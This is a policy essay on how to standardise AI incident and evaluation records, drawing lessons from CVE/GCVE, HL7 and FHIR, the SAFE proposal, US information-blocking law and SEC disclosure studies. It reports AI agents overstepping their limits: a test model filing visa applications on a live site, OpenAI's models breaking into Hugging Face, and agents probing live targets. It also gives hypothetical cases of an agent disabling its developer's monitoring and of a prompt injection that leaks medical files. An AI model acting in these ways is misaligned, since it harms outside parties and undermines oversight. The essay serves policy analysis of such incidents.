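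Software security has experience with two intermediate schemes. One is CVE, the long-established catalogue of publicly known software flaws. It authorises vendors and other organisations to assign numbers within a defined scope and under common rules, so security teams around the world can refer to the same flaw by the same number, such as CVE-2023-40224. In 2025, the US government's contract with MITRE, the nonprofit that runs CVE, nearly lapsed. CyberScoop reports that a last-minute extension averted an immediate collapse but that the scare exposed the programme's dependence on a single funder.

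GCVE, a decentralised scheme announced in April 2025, gives each issuer a number and lets it assign identifiers under that number as it likes. Dulaunoy (2026) describes the design in *GCVE* as a member of the Luxembourg computer-security centre that leads the scheme. In the identifier GCVE-1-2026-12345, the 1 stands for that centre. Issuers can keep their existing identifier numbers (GCVE, *Recommendations and Best Practices for ID Allocation*, 2026). For example, VDB-305076, an entry in a private vulnerability database, becomes GCVE-100-305076 (VulDB, *Global CVE Allocation System*). CVE has the prefix 0. A digitally signed directory lists the issuers, so a recipient can check which one each prefix belongs to.

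GCVE prevents two flaws from getting the same identifier, but one flaw can have several. GCVE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* calls this intentional. Issuers may disagree about a flaw's scope or severity, and no central body decides who is right. Issuers can label the relationship between two records as "equal", "subset", "overlap" or "opposes", among others, and users choose which issuers to trust. This suits a security team that wants every available opinion. It is less helpful to someone counting incidents, because duplicates remain until somebody links them, and GCVE recommends cross-references but does not require them.

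| Scheme | Who issues numbers | Handling of duplicates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central register | One office | The office checks before issuing | Queues, and one budget |
| Developer's own numbers | Each developer | Nobody checks across companies | Outsiders' reports may get no number |
| CVE | Authorised organisations under common rules | Common rules and defined scopes | Dependence on one funder |
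| GCVE | Independent issuers, each with a prefix | Issuers label related records | Missing links leave duplicates |

ETSI modelled its AICIE framework on GCVE but did not copy the numbering. The framework defines an incident identifier without specifying its format or who may issue one, and its directory has no issuer numbers. Two databases could therefore both follow the specification and give different incidents the same identifier.

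An AI exchange should probably use GCVE's prefixes and add a shared index of links. *Grand Duchy of Luxembourg*, a case study, describes a similar national index, which identifies patients across systems that each have their own numbers for them. In an AI version, developers would number their models, deployers would number their agents' configurations, and whoever first reported an incident would number the incident. Anthropic, the Philadelphia police and a public database could each keep their own number for the false tip, and the index would record that all three refer to the same incident.

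Somebody has to be paid to maintain such an index, so it would share some of CVE's dependence on funding. Letting anyone download a full copy would at least allow another organisation to take over if the money ran out. When issuers disagree about whether two reports match, the index's staff would also have to settle the question or publish two totals.

### How the AI Incident Database groups reports

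The AI Incident Database avoids much of the duplicate problem by recording reports and incidents separately. A report is typically a news article. An incident is an event with its own number, title and summary. When someone submits an article, an editor decides whether it describes a new incident or belongs under an existing one. Fifty articles about one crash therefore count as one incident and 50 reports.

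Editors still need a rule for deciding whether similar events count as one incident or several. McGregor lists research on indexing "incidents, issues, and variants" as part of the database's work. A variant has the same cause as a known incident, involves the same AI system and causes similar harm. The category is useful when a chatbot gives the same dangerous answer to hundreds of people, because recording each case as a separate incident would swamp the database and recording only one would hide the scale.

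Without a rule for counting incidents, the 20 visa applications could be recorded as 20 incidents, as one, or as two, since the model filed one in May and the rest in August. CVE generally gives separate numbers to flaws that can be fixed independently. By that logic, the applications are one incident with 20 occurrences, because cutting the test's access to the live website would have stopped them all. That seems the best default for AI, provided the record includes the number of occurrences for anyone who prefers to count applications.

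The database relies on people to read the reports, and they will sometimes disagree. In the Indiana study, two reviewers judged each pair of patient records and disagreed on 13% of the pairs that the initial filter had missed. Incident reports are longer and vaguer than a name and address, so an exchange should expect its editors to disagree at least as often and should let them record "possibly the same event".

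### Joining tests to incidents

The main benefit of matching identifiers is that researchers can find out which tests predicted incidents. Suppose a company runs two versions of an assistant under one product name. In testing, prompt-injection attacks succeed in 12% of attempts against version A and 3% against version B. Each version then handles 10 million sessions, and the company confirms 24 injection incidents with A and five with B.

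If both sets of records include version numbers, a researcher can see that the version with the worse test result had almost five times as many incidents. With only the product name, the researcher has 29 incidents in 20 million sessions and can't tell which of the two test scores applies to which incidents. The number of sessions also matters, because if A had handled 50 million and B 10 million, their incident rates would have been about the same.

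Two model versions are too few to establish that a test predicts anything, so researchers will need to pool many models from several developers. They will also have to avoid trying test after test until one appears to work. If they compare 100 tests that predict nothing with the incident records, and accept any result that chance would produce at most 5% of the time, about five will appear to work.

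A good test can also look worthless because the developer acted on the result. Suppose version A scores poorly, the developer responds by adding a filter before release, and no incidents follow. The score will look like a false alarm unless researchers know what the developer changed between the test and the release. The filtered system should therefore get its own configuration number, with a link to the version that scored poorly.

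## Choose who writes the standard and how much it leaves open

An organisation needs to own the record formats and identifiers, which means publishing the definitions, settling arguments about them and issuing new versions. It also has to decide how much to leave to the people who fill in the records. In health care, Health Level Seven (HL7) has written standards that differ widely in how much they leave open.

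Volunteers write HL7's standards in their own time or on their employers' time, according to *1. Introduction*, the opening chapter of the version 2 standard. Anyone can join HL7, and around 2011 each of its three yearly meetings attracted 500 to 550 people. Open membership still favours organisations that can pay somebody to attend, which a large software company can do far more easily than a small clinic.

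### Version 2: cheap and flexible

HL7 released version 2 in the late 1980s. A version 2 message is a few lines of text with vertical bars between the fields. One line identifies the patient, another the test and another the result. A programmer can write a message in a text editor, so vendors could add version 2 to their existing software at little cost. It is still the most used standard for exchanging health information in the United States. In 2024 HL7 said that 95% of American healthcare organisations used it, and the National Library of Medicine's *Health Data Standards and Terminologies* repeats that figure.

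Version 2 was easy to agree on because it left many disagreements unresolved. Many fields are optional, and a hospital can add its own lines for anything the standard lacks. If two hospitals have ten optional fields to settle, and each field is either used or not, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, even before considering what the sender puts in the fields. Beeler (1998), who led much of the work on version 3, wrote that a single connection could take many weeks of an analyst's time.

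Grahame Grieve, an Australian developer who co-chaired HL7's modelling group, describes the results on his blog, Health Intersections. In *HL7 standards V2 vs V3* (2011), he writes that most implementations ignore many of the core fields and most messages misuse most of them. Several Australian vendors spent "inordinate amounts of time" adjusting messages so that one system could read another's. In *HL7 Progress Report* (2012), he adds that knowing one v2 interface does not tell you how another works.

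HL7 could not easily repair this, because it had promised to keep new versions compatible with old ones. Customers also had little to hold a vendor to. In *2. Control (continued)*, a chapter of version 2.6, HL7 concedes that compliance had "historically been impossible to define and measure in a meaningful way". AICIE is heading for the same problems, because 22 of its 30 fields are optional and it allows free text almost everywhere.

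### Version 3: one model for everything

In the mid-1990s HL7 set out to remove the variation. Its members built one abstract model of health care, the Reference Information Model, and derived every message from it. In this model a blood test, a prescription and an operation are all kinds of "act", and people and things take part in acts through roles. To define a laboratory report, a committee started from the general model and restricted or removed the parts that laboratory reports did not need. Every message represented dates and doses the same way, but a programmer who only wanted to send a test result had to learn the layers of abstract models behind it.

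Grieve announced in Health Intersections' *HL7 needs a fresh look because V3 has failed* (2011) that version 3 had not become the general solution HL7 wanted. He was careful to add that it worked for anyone with enough skill and money. Among his reasons, two seem especially relevant to AI:

- The design process required nearly all the modelling at the start, because changes later were so expensive. The models came out too large to use without a big programme and expert insiders.
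- Most of the inconsistency was not of HL7's making. Hospitals do things differently, and a consistent model of health care does not make them stop.

*Deconstructing the Interoperability Stack*, a later scholarly comparison, likewise attributes version 3's poor uptake to rigid modelling and a steep learning curve. Grieve also published a counterpoint, *HL7 can have a fresh look because v3 succeeded* (Health Intersections, 2011), pointing out that the heads of five or six national programmes cared enough to join the review.

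One part of version 3, the Clinical Document Architecture, did spread, and Grieve thinks it succeeded almost in spite of the rest. It is a format for whole documents, such as discharge letters, with coded data beside text that a person can read. If the recipient's software can't interpret the codes, a doctor can still read the letter. An AI incident record should keep its plain-language account for the same reason, however good the code lists become.

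### FHIR: small parts that programmers could use

In August 2011 Grieve circulated a draft of a much simpler health standard, modeled on the web interface of Highrise, a commercial program for managing business contacts. The draft covered enough to exchange laboratory reports. Grieve (2011) wrote in *Letter to RFH Readers* that he wanted programmers and hospital technology chiefs to look at it for a few minutes and then build something.

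The draft consisted of "resources", small self-contained records for things like a patient or a test result. Grieve kept the version 3 model in the background and mapped the resources to it, so programmers benefited from its rigour without having to study it. He left open whether HL7 could govern the standard in a way that produced the right number of resources. He gave the draft to HL7, and it became FHIR.

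HL7 published the first version of the standard in 2013. The first release for trial use had 49 resources, according to *Musculoskeletal Disorder (MSD) Health Data Collection, Personalized Management and Exchange*, a paper that includes a history of the standard. From 2012, HL7 held public test events called connectathons, where programmers from rival companies sat in one room and tried to exchange records. They could fix a mistake there in an afternoon, before it reached a hospital and possibly lost their company a contract.

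HL7 later tied a resource's official status to this kind of evidence. To reach level 2 of HL7's maturity scale, a resource has to work between at least three independently developed systems. Level 5 requires at least five systems in real use, in more than one country. Version 3's committees had no comparable requirement to find out early whether anyone could use their models.

FHIR was not designed to cover everything. *A Data Transformation Methodology*, a study of converting health data, explains that users adapt the common resources through "profiles", which can make an optional field compulsory, limit its values or add new fields. For example, the basic patient resource does not require a name, but the American profile, US Core, requires a name, a gender and an identifier. Without such profiles, FHIR would have repeated version 2's mistake.

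### How Argonaut narrowed it

By 2014 the US government had spent years paying hospitals to adopt electronic records. According to the JASON Task Force (2014), a report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, concluded that the programme's first two stages had not achieved meaningful interoperability "in any practical sense". The FHIR standard looked promising, but it was still a draft that two vendors could implement in incompatible ways.

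That December, vendors and hospitals announced the Argonaut Project to speed it up. The vendors included Epic, Cerner, Meditech, athenahealth and McKesson, and the hospitals included the Mayo Clinic and Intermountain Healthcare. John Halamka, a hospital technology chief who helped lead the project, described its scope in Geekdoctor's *Kindling FHIR* (2014). Argonaut would pay for just two profiles, one for retrieving documents and one for retrieving 16 types of data, such as medications, allergies and laboratory results. The target date was May 2015.

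Argonaut's work became the basis for US Core. In 2020, a federal rule required certified software to offer an interface using US Core and FHIR's fourth release, and vendors had until the end of 2022 to comply. The rule came about nine years after Grieve's first draft, when the largest vendors had already been using versions of the format for some time.

### England and the European Union

In England, by contrast, the government launched the National Programme for IT in 2002 to give every NHS patient an electronic care record. The programme divided the country into regions, hired a few large suppliers to install standard systems across them, and chose version 3 for many of the national messages.

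In May 2011 the National Audit Office, which checks public spending for Parliament, reported that the £2.7 billion spent so far on detailed care records systems had not been value for money. It had no confidence that the remaining £4.3 billion would be better spent. In September the government announced that it would dismantle the programme.

CDISC Guru (2011), a blog about clinical data standards, notes that critics had long objected to the choice of version 3 and to the belief that it would solve every problem at once. The programme also had problems beyond the format. Accenture and Fujitsu, two of the main suppliers, left before finishing the work, and many hospitals resisted systems they had not chosen. Some national parts of the programme worked, including the broadband network. Grieve himself declined to say that national programmes should have avoided version 3.

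The European Health Data Space regulation, in force since March 2025, lets hospitals choose their own software, but vendors have to include a component that sends and receives records in a common European format and another that logs who looked at them. The European Commission has until March 2027 to specify the format. Countries have to make patient summaries and prescriptions exchangeable by March 2029, and scans, laboratory results and discharge reports by March 2031. Nobody will know for several years whether this works better than England's approach, but a vendor can comply without replacing every hospital's system.

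### Should governments mandate only what already works?

Halamka warned in 2014 that regulators should not force FHIR into federal rules before it was mature, because "we have to learn what works and what doesn't", according to Healthcare Innovation. The American history supports him on the format. Vendors tested FHIR, Argonaut narrowed it, and the government then required something that software companies knew how to build. England's experience also supports him, but only weakly, because so much else went wrong there.

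The same advice would have been bad for the duty to share. Hospitals had certified software for years without routinely exchanging records, and there was little sign that the market would fix this alone. Even Argonaut's list of 16 data types came from the government's certification criteria. It seems best to require exchange early and mandate the exact format later, once several organisations have made the format work. The European Health Data Space does roughly this, although it set the deadlines before anyone could know how hard the format would be to implement.

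The EU and California already require developers to report a narrow set of AI incidents, but there is no common format for the reports. A legislature that wrote one into a statute now would probably regret it, since the US agencies only defined "control incident" in October 2026. But six years passed between the Cures Act and the deadline for the FHIR interface, and an AI format that took as long would be out of date when it arrived. The 2020 rule has a useful provision for this problem, which lets vendors move to newer versions of a standard once the health IT office approves them, without waiting for another rule.

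### Does waiting hand the standard to the largest vendors?

Argonaut looks like good evidence that it does. Its members included the companies with the most to lose from easy exchange, since a hospital that can move its records can also change its supplier. Micky Tripathi, who managed the project, said it showed that private industry could now take the lead in interoperability, according to Health Data Management's *HL7 to Accelerate FHIR Specification*.

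But the vendors did not get everything they wanted. The government had chosen the data types, and HL7 owned the standard. In January 2020, Epic's chief executive, Judy Faulkner, urged hospitals to oppose the federal rule, citing patient privacy, but the government issued it anyway. The vendors may have influenced what the interface leaves out. Halamka had hoped that outside apps would both read and write records, but the 2020 rule required only reading. There were also safety reasons for that limit, so it is hard to know how much the vendors were responsible for it.

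Another problem with waiting is that people get used to whatever they have. Palfrey and Gasser found in *Interop* that bad decisions about interoperability are hard to undo, which they saw especially in libraries and e-health. For example, 13 years after Grieve drafted the replacement for Version 2, almost every American healthcare organisation was still using Version 2.

The danger of capture is greater in AI because outsiders often can't see a developer's logs, whereas a hospital could read its own records even if Epic wrote the format. If AI developers alone decided what an incident record contains, outsiders might not know which fields were missing. Governments should therefore help draft the standard now, even if they wait to make it compulsory.

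### Who wants to write the AI standard

Seven organisations or groups have a serious claim to some part of the work.

| Contender | What it offers | What it mainly wants | Weakness as sole author |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Shared definitions and 29 reporting criteria | Incident counts that countries can compare | Little technical detail about causes |
| ETSI | AICIE, a published format and directory | A decentralised way to find and share records | Broken schemas, few compulsory fields |
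| CEN-CENELEC | European standards supporting the AI Act | A recognised way for companies to comply | European scope, late standards |
| ISO/IEC | International standards | Agreement among national standards bodies | Slow consensus |
| NIST's centre, CAISSI | Definitions and voluntary practices for agents | Readiness for incidents, with a focus on security | No power to require reports |
| EvalEval Coalition | Every Eval Ever | Evaluation results that others can reuse | Does not cover incidents |
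| SAFE | A proposed exchange for agent security incidents | Shared lessons and better defences | Narrow view of harm |

ETSI has already built its incident container from the OECD's criteria, and *When it comes to AI incidents*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, says that ISO is considering building on them too. The article distinguishes accidents from deliberate attacks, and warns that the security community may not adopt the OECD framework because it lacks information needed to handle cybersecurity problems.

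ETSI identified three groups of users with different needs: independent collectors of incidents, governments running national repositories, and companies dealing with flaws in their own products. Its answer was to let each group keep its own format and to publish a directory connecting them. A directory helps people find a record, but they still have to understand it.

A standard from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC can give companies legal protection that ETSI's AICIE, an ordinary technical specification, does not. If the Commission formally recognises the standard under the AI Act, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have procedures for reporting serious incidents, so a European standard on quality management could push companies towards a particular reporting form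 without making it compulsory.

NIST is still deciding what to standardise. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, May 2026) proposed two categories: attacks on AI systems, and harm from their misuse or malfunction. The visa applications that Anthropic's model filed fit neither category well, since they involved no attacker and no clear victim. The October definition of a control incident covers such cases. NIST plans to update its general guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents, and its workshop report calls for clearer responsibilities among developers, deployers and users.

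### The SAFE proposal

The newest candidate came from industry. On 4 August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance asked for comments on a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) in the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The named drafters are Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat. Hugging Face had a new reason to care, because OpenAI's models had broken into its infrastructure the month before.

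Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes the draft and puts the alliance at more than 120 organisations. A SAFE member would have to report when an AI system:

- gets into or exploits somebody else's system without authorisation;
- breaches confidential information;
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

Members would also report certain near misses. According to the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," so a developer could not avoid reporting by saying that its model thought the target was a simulation. This is sensible, since several of the 2026 break-ins happened because models or their operators misunderstood where the test environment ended.

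Members would tell affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days. They would publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for notifying customers. The duty to tell affected organisations is especially valuable because the main AI reporting laws don't require it.

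SAFE would require members to keep the prompts, the agent's tool calls and the permissions it had. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, compared the agent's harness to an aircraft's flight recorder. These records are excellent for investigating a break-in but less useful for investigating a chatbot that encourages self-harm or a hiring tool that discriminates, and it is unclear whether SAFE would cover either case. The drafters include security companies and suppliers of AI infrastructure, which may explain their focus on intrusions.

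The proposal says that no single vendor or part of the industry should control SAFE's findings. Government agencies could join only as "non-controlling observers". That may make companies more willing to talk, but nobody with legal power could make a member improve a bad report. SAFE also offers no formal legal protection to those who report. The announcement doesn't name Anthropic, Google or OpenAI among the drafters, although their agents caused the best-known break-ins of 2026. The exchange would be much less useful without these companies.

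### Where the definitions diverge

The US definition of a control incident depends mainly on what the agent did, while the EU's definition of a serious incident depends on the harm that followed.

The table applies both definitions and SAFE's draft to five events. The last three are hypothetical, and several answers are judgements a lawyer could dispute.

| Event | US control incident | EU serious incident | SAFE report |
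|---|---|---|---|
| A test model files visa applications on a live site | Probably | Probably not | Doubtful, because the form was open to the public |
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| An attacker's hidden instruction makes an agent leak medical files | No, because the attacker instructed it | Possibly, as a breach of rights | Yes |
| A hiring tool rejects applicants because of their ethnicity | No | Yes, if the effect is large enough | No |
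| An agent disables its developer's monitoring, with no outside effect | Yes | No | Perhaps, as a near miss |

No two columns match. A company can't infer a European "yes" from an American one, because the two answers depend on different facts. NIST, NSA and CISA exclude attacks like the one in the third row so that their category covers only agents acting on their own, which is useful for studying loss of control. But the leak harms patients no matter who instructed the agent, and an exchange that stored only control incidents would miss the case.

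The authorities do not need to agree on one definition if each record contains the facts both definitions depend on, including who instructed the action.

### One format, a shared core, or translation

In Health Intersections' *Law #3* (2011), Grieve argues that healthcare software can be cheap, flexible or interoperable, but only two of the three, though he accepts that a designer can compromise a little on each. In another Health Intersections post, *Law #2* (2011), he adds that moving complexity elsewhere does not get rid of it. Both rules help in choosing between designs like these because they make it easier to see who would bear the expense and complexity of each.

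With one mandated format, every reporter has to put its records into that format. Regulators get records they can compare immediately, and a company needs to build only one system. But whoever writes the format has to anticipate everything from a chatbot's bad medical advice to an agent's escape from a test environment. They would probably either write something as large as version 3 or leave so much free text that the records stop being comparable. Mandates work in settled fields such as drug-safety reporting, but AI incident reporting isn't settled yet.

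Translation lets everyone keep their own format and gives the work to whoever maintains the converters. If each of n formats has to convert directly into every other, this takes n × (n − 1) converters. For the 31 formats from which Batzner and colleagues collected evaluation results, that would be:

31 × 30 = 930

Converting all 31 formats into one common format takes only 31 converters. If one source changes its layout, one converter needs repair. With direct translation between formats, 60 would need repair, because 30 convert from the changed format and 30 convert into it.

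Translating evaluation records into a common format already works reasonably well because most harnesses record similar things in different ways. It works badly for incident records because software can rename a field or convert a time zone, but it can't determine whether anyone was injured if the original form had no question about injuries.

For incidents, a small shared core with extensions is the better choice. Everyone would fill in the same short record, such as the 15 fields proposed earlier, and each specialised group would add what it needs. The AI Office could add the EU product identifier, SAFE could add the agent's credentials, and a banking regulator could add the amount of money an agent moved. This option takes more work to govern than it first seems, because unrestricted extensions would turn into version 2's local fields, and a core that grew to satisfy everyone would turn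 into version 3.

In FHIR, each extension has a web address that identifies its definition, so a recipient can look it up instead of guessing. FHIR also separates ordinary extensions, which a recipient may ignore, from "modifier" extensions, which change the meaning of the record. Suppose a laboratory sends a practice report of an agent escaping as part of a drill. If "this was a drill" is an ordinary extension, a recipient that doesn't recognise it will count the drill as a real escape. If it is a modifier extension, the recipient's software has to stop and refer the report to a person.

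### A workable division of the job

No single contender should write the whole core. The OECD is best placed to maintain the definitions of harm, and NIST's centre is best placed to maintain the definition of a control incident. ETSI already has a format, so it could publish the combined core, provided it repairs the schemas and makes more fields compulsory. CEN-CENELEC and ISO/IEC could adopt the result once it is stable. SAFE could write the extension for intrusions, and the EvalEval Coalition should keep running Every Eval Ever, with the same fields for the model version and tools.

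The group that drafts the core should be small and include people who will have to use it. At a minimum, it should have two or three of the developers that hold the logs, an outside evaluator, a regulator from each side of the Atlantic, an editor from a public incident database, and an organisation that an AI agent has harmed. Somebody should pay the expenses of members without a large employer, because open meetings like HL7's are of little use to volunteers who can't afford the trip.

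Three independent organisations should have successfully exchanged a field before it enters the core, as FHIR requires at level 2. Three AI developers could make up most of the frontier industry and could easily agree on a field that suits only them, so at least one of the three organisations should be a recipient, such as a regulator or an incident database. The recipient should be able to reject a field it can't use.

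## Remove the reasons to withhold records

A company that can produce a record in the agreed format may still choose not to share it. American hospitals and their software vendors withheld health records even when their systems could exchange them, and in 2016 Congress banned the practice, calling it "information blocking". There is decent evidence about why they withheld records, but much less that the ban changed their behaviour.

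### Why hospitals and vendors held records back

A hospital that sends a patient's history to a rival makes it easier for the patient to leave. Software vendors likewise worried about losing hospitals as customers. By the end of 2014, the federal government had paid more than $28 billion in incentives for electronic records, and Congress asked the Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC) how much deliberate blocking of records was going on.

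ONC's *Report on Health Information Blocking* (2015) defines information blocking as knowing and unreasonable interference with the exchange or use of electronic health information. ONC drew on about 60 unsolicited complaints from 2014, interviews, public testimony and earlier research. Most complaints concerned vendors. Some allegedly charged a fee every time a user sent, received or searched for a record. Others barred customers from using a competing exchange service, even one the government had certified.

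Critics mainly accused hospitals of restricting records to control referrals, which determine where a patient goes for the next scan or operation. ONC describes one case in which the software could send secure messages to a large network of doctors. To keep messages from reaching competitors, somebody had set it up so that users had to pick the recipient from a drop-down list of doctors in the hospital's own group.

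Hospitals most often cited privacy and security law to defend their restrictions. They were often right, and ONC does not count a refusal as blocking when the law requires it. But some refused to share records for a patient's treatment by citing HIPAA, the federal health privacy rule, which specifically permits such sharing. This excuse is convenient because the person asking for the record may not know the law well enough to challenge it.

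Vendors cited security too, and gave business reasons for their charges. ONC accepted that some systems cost more to connect than others, and that a vendor may not build exchange software if it can't earn a return on it. ONC did not think costs explained all the variation in fees, but it could not confirm any case because it had no access to the vendors' contracts or cost data and had mostly heard one side.

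### How common was it?

Better evidence comes from what hospitals did. Miller and Tucker (2014), whose study ONC summarises, found that larger hospital systems were more likely than smaller ones to exchange records internally but less likely to exchange them with outside hospitals. Systems that exchange records internally evidently have the technology and staff to do it. Competition is a plausible explanation, though connecting to an outsider's software also costs more than connecting two copies of your own.

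Two surveys asked organisations that run health information exchanges, which connect hospitals and clinics in a region, about information blocking. Adler-Milstein and Pfeifer (2017) surveyed the leaders of 60 exchange efforts. Half said that vendors routinely blocked information, and a quarter said the same of hospitals and health systems. In a 2019 survey, conducted before the federal rules took effect, 55% of exchange organisations said vendors blocked information at least sometimes, and 30% said health systems did (Everson and colleagues, 2021). The most common complaint was about unreasonably high prices, which 42% said vendors routinely charged.

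The two surveys can't show whether blocking rose or fell, because they used different thresholds ("routinely" and "at least sometimes"). The 55% figure also doesn't mean that 55% of vendors engaged in blocking, since one large vendor that dealt with every exchange could account for all the reports. The respondents paid the vendors' fees and competed with the vendors' own networks, so they knew the prices first-hand but also had a motive to call them unreasonable.

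More recently, ONC found that fewer health information exchanges were reporting information blocking, though some companies may still be doing it frequently (Olsen, 2026, *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking*).

### What the Cures Act prohibits

The information-blocking provision of the 21st Century Cures Act covers developers of certified health software, health information networks and exchanges, and healthcare providers. A practice counts as information blocking if it is likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information, so an investigator does not have to show that a particular transfer failed.

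A developer or network breaks the law if it knew, or should have known, that a practice was likely to interfere with sharing records. Spencer Fane's *Information blocking enforcement on the horizon* explains that a provider does so only if it also knew the practice was unreasonable. The extra requirement makes sense for a small clinic that can't alter its own software, but it also gives a large hospital system an easier defence than its vendor has.

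The 2020 federal rule then listed eight exceptions, for preventing harm, privacy, security, infeasible requests, maintenance downtime, the manner of exchange, fees and licensing. Later rules added two more, one for exchange through a national network and one for protecting people from legal action over reproductive care. Each exception has conditions. For example, a holder that claims a request is infeasible has to explain why in writing within ten business days. The fees exception addresses the vendors' complaint about cost by allowing a reasonable profit, but it doesn't let them charge whatever they like.

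Developers and networks face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Providers are not fined, but they can lose Medicare money. *10 ways your practice could be information blocking without knowing it* (Reynolds, 2026) reports that a clinician found to have blocked information loses credit for using electronic records in that performance period, and that ONC publishes the clinician's name.

### Complaints without penalties

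The information-blocking rules took effect only in April 2021, more than four years after the Act. Penalties for developers and networks followed in September 2023, and Medicare consequences for providers in mid-2024 (Alston & Bird, 2026). In September 2025, the health department's inspector general and ONC promised to put more resources into enforcement (HHS OIG, *Information blocking enforcement alert*, 2025). In February 2026, ONC announced that it had begun sending software developers letters of nonconformity, which can lead to a product losing its certification. Healthcare Dive called this the first potential enforcement action in nearly a decade.

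People had been complaining throughout. ASTP (2025), the same office under its other name, counted 1,336 possible claims from April 2021 to the end of August 2025, or about 25 a month. Reynolds reports that the total had reached 2,450 by October 2026, or more than 80 a month since the earlier count. It seems more likely that people learned where to complain from the enforcement campaign than that blocking became more common.

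The targets of complaints also changed. In 2014 most were about vendors, but 1,062 of the claims up to August 2025 were about providers, about five times as many as were about developers. Patients filed over 700 of the submissions, according to Compliance Today (2026), and patients deal with a clinic, not with the company that wrote its software. A complaints office for AI records would similarly hear about the deployers that people can see, and much less about the developer that holds the logs.

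Five years after the information blocking rules took effect, nobody had received a public penalty, according to Parsons Behle's *Information blocking enforcement has arrived*, and none appears to have followed since. Most cases were never likely to bring a penalty, because the inspector general gives priority to conduct that harmed patients, lasted a long time, cost public programmes money or was done with actual knowledge. In October 2026 the government also postponed its proposed changes to the rules (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*), and the vendors' trade group, the EHR Association (2026), welcomed the delay.

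The ban may still have helped. Companies change their contracts when lawyers warn them about a million-dollar penalty, and fewer exchange organisations now report blocking. But the same federal rule required certified software to have a standard interface, which made some kinds of blocking harder regardless of motive, and nobody can say how much the ban and the interface each contributed. It is easier to learn from the delay of several years between the government announcing the ban and anyone being able to enforce it.

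### What AI companies stand to lose

Fees and lock-in, the main complaints against health software vendors, should matter much less for AI incident records. Customers don't need a developer's incident file in order to switch to a rival's model. Developers have more to fear from bad publicity and from the lawsuits that McGregor blames for their silence. (Legal protection for candid reports is a separate remedy from a ban on withholding.)

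Competition gives companies another reason to withhold records. Rivals can learn from a candid report of a failure and use it to court the reporting company's customers. They can also learn from a detailed evaluation record what an unreleased model can do. And a company that reports alone looks more dangerous than competitors that had the same failures and said nothing. This is a good argument for requiring every company to report, which would remove the disadvantage of going first.

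### What companies tell investors

Publicly traded companies already have to tell shareholders about important risks, and two 2026 studies examined whether AI incidents turn up in those disclosures.

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, began with 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database. They could link 307 of these to one of 21 companies that file domestic reports with the SEC. For each linked incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months.

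| Strongest disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only a general warning about that technology or type of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Only 84 of the 278 general warnings covered both the technology and the kind of harm involved. The few incidents that companies disclosed tended to involve large losses or formal legal proceedings, including reported impacts of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car business. The study did not find that companies were more likely to disclose severe incidents than minor ones, but with only seven disclosures in total, it could have missed even a large difference.

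Chincholikar and Chawla checked their keyword searches by reading every relevant filing for 40 of the undisclosed incidents. They found no missed disclosures.

The larger study, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), combined three incident databases and used Claude models, checked against human coders, to compare 1,901 incidents with the filings of the companies involved. The companies had reported 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%. The two studies are not fully independent because both use the AI Incident Database, but their teams used different methods and got almost the same low figure.

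Allmendinger and colleagues also checked whether the company had warned investors about the type of risk involved, either before or after the incident. For half of the incidents it had not, though that share fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies had disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation.

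The studies show that investor disclosure is a poor source of incident records. The SEC requires companies to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a misleading image in Google's search results will never be important to the finances of a company as large as Alphabet. An exchange that relied on investor disclosure would receive records of expensive failures but almost none of harms that cost the company little. Neither study shows that companies broke the law or hid anything, and most of these incidents were already public.

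*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the system with AI reporting modelled on the SEC's four-day rule for cybersecurity incidents. This would produce faster and more specific reports about events that affect share prices, but it would not cover private companies. Allmendinger and colleagues found that OpenAI, a private company, was linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet.

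A company planning to sell shares has a reason to avoid bad news before the sale, but its lawyers have a reason to disclose anything that buyers might later sue over. Anthropic, as Hoefer notes, filed for a planned public offering in October 2026, the same month that it disclosed its model's visa applications. This single case can't show which motive is usually stronger.

### Who decides what an evaluator may publish

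An outside evaluator could fill some of these gaps, but the developer usually decides what the evaluator can see and may also control what it publishes. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, the evaluator METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the evaluation. METR added that none of its other published reports had needed such approval.

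Some developer review is justified, because an evaluator may have seen trade secrets or a security flaw that the developer hasn't fixed yet. But a general right of approval lets the developer remove embarrassing findings as easily as ones that would be dangerous to publish, and readers can't tell which it removed. Even if the developer has no veto, an evaluator that wants access to its next model has a reason to soften criticism of the current one.

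A narrower arrangement would let the developer check a draft for listed kinds of sensitive detail within a fixed time. The evaluator would keep control of its conclusions, mark each deletion with the reason for it, and say what access it requested but did not receive. That last right may be the most valuable, because readers can judge an investigation much better if they know which questions the investigators could not pursue. GovAI notes that the voluntary investigations into recent incidents, including the Hugging Face breach, left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited.

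If evaluators had a right to publish, developers could respond by inviting none. This is a serious objection as long as outside access is voluntary, so the right would work best where a law or a customer also requires an outside evaluation.

### The OpenAI dismissals

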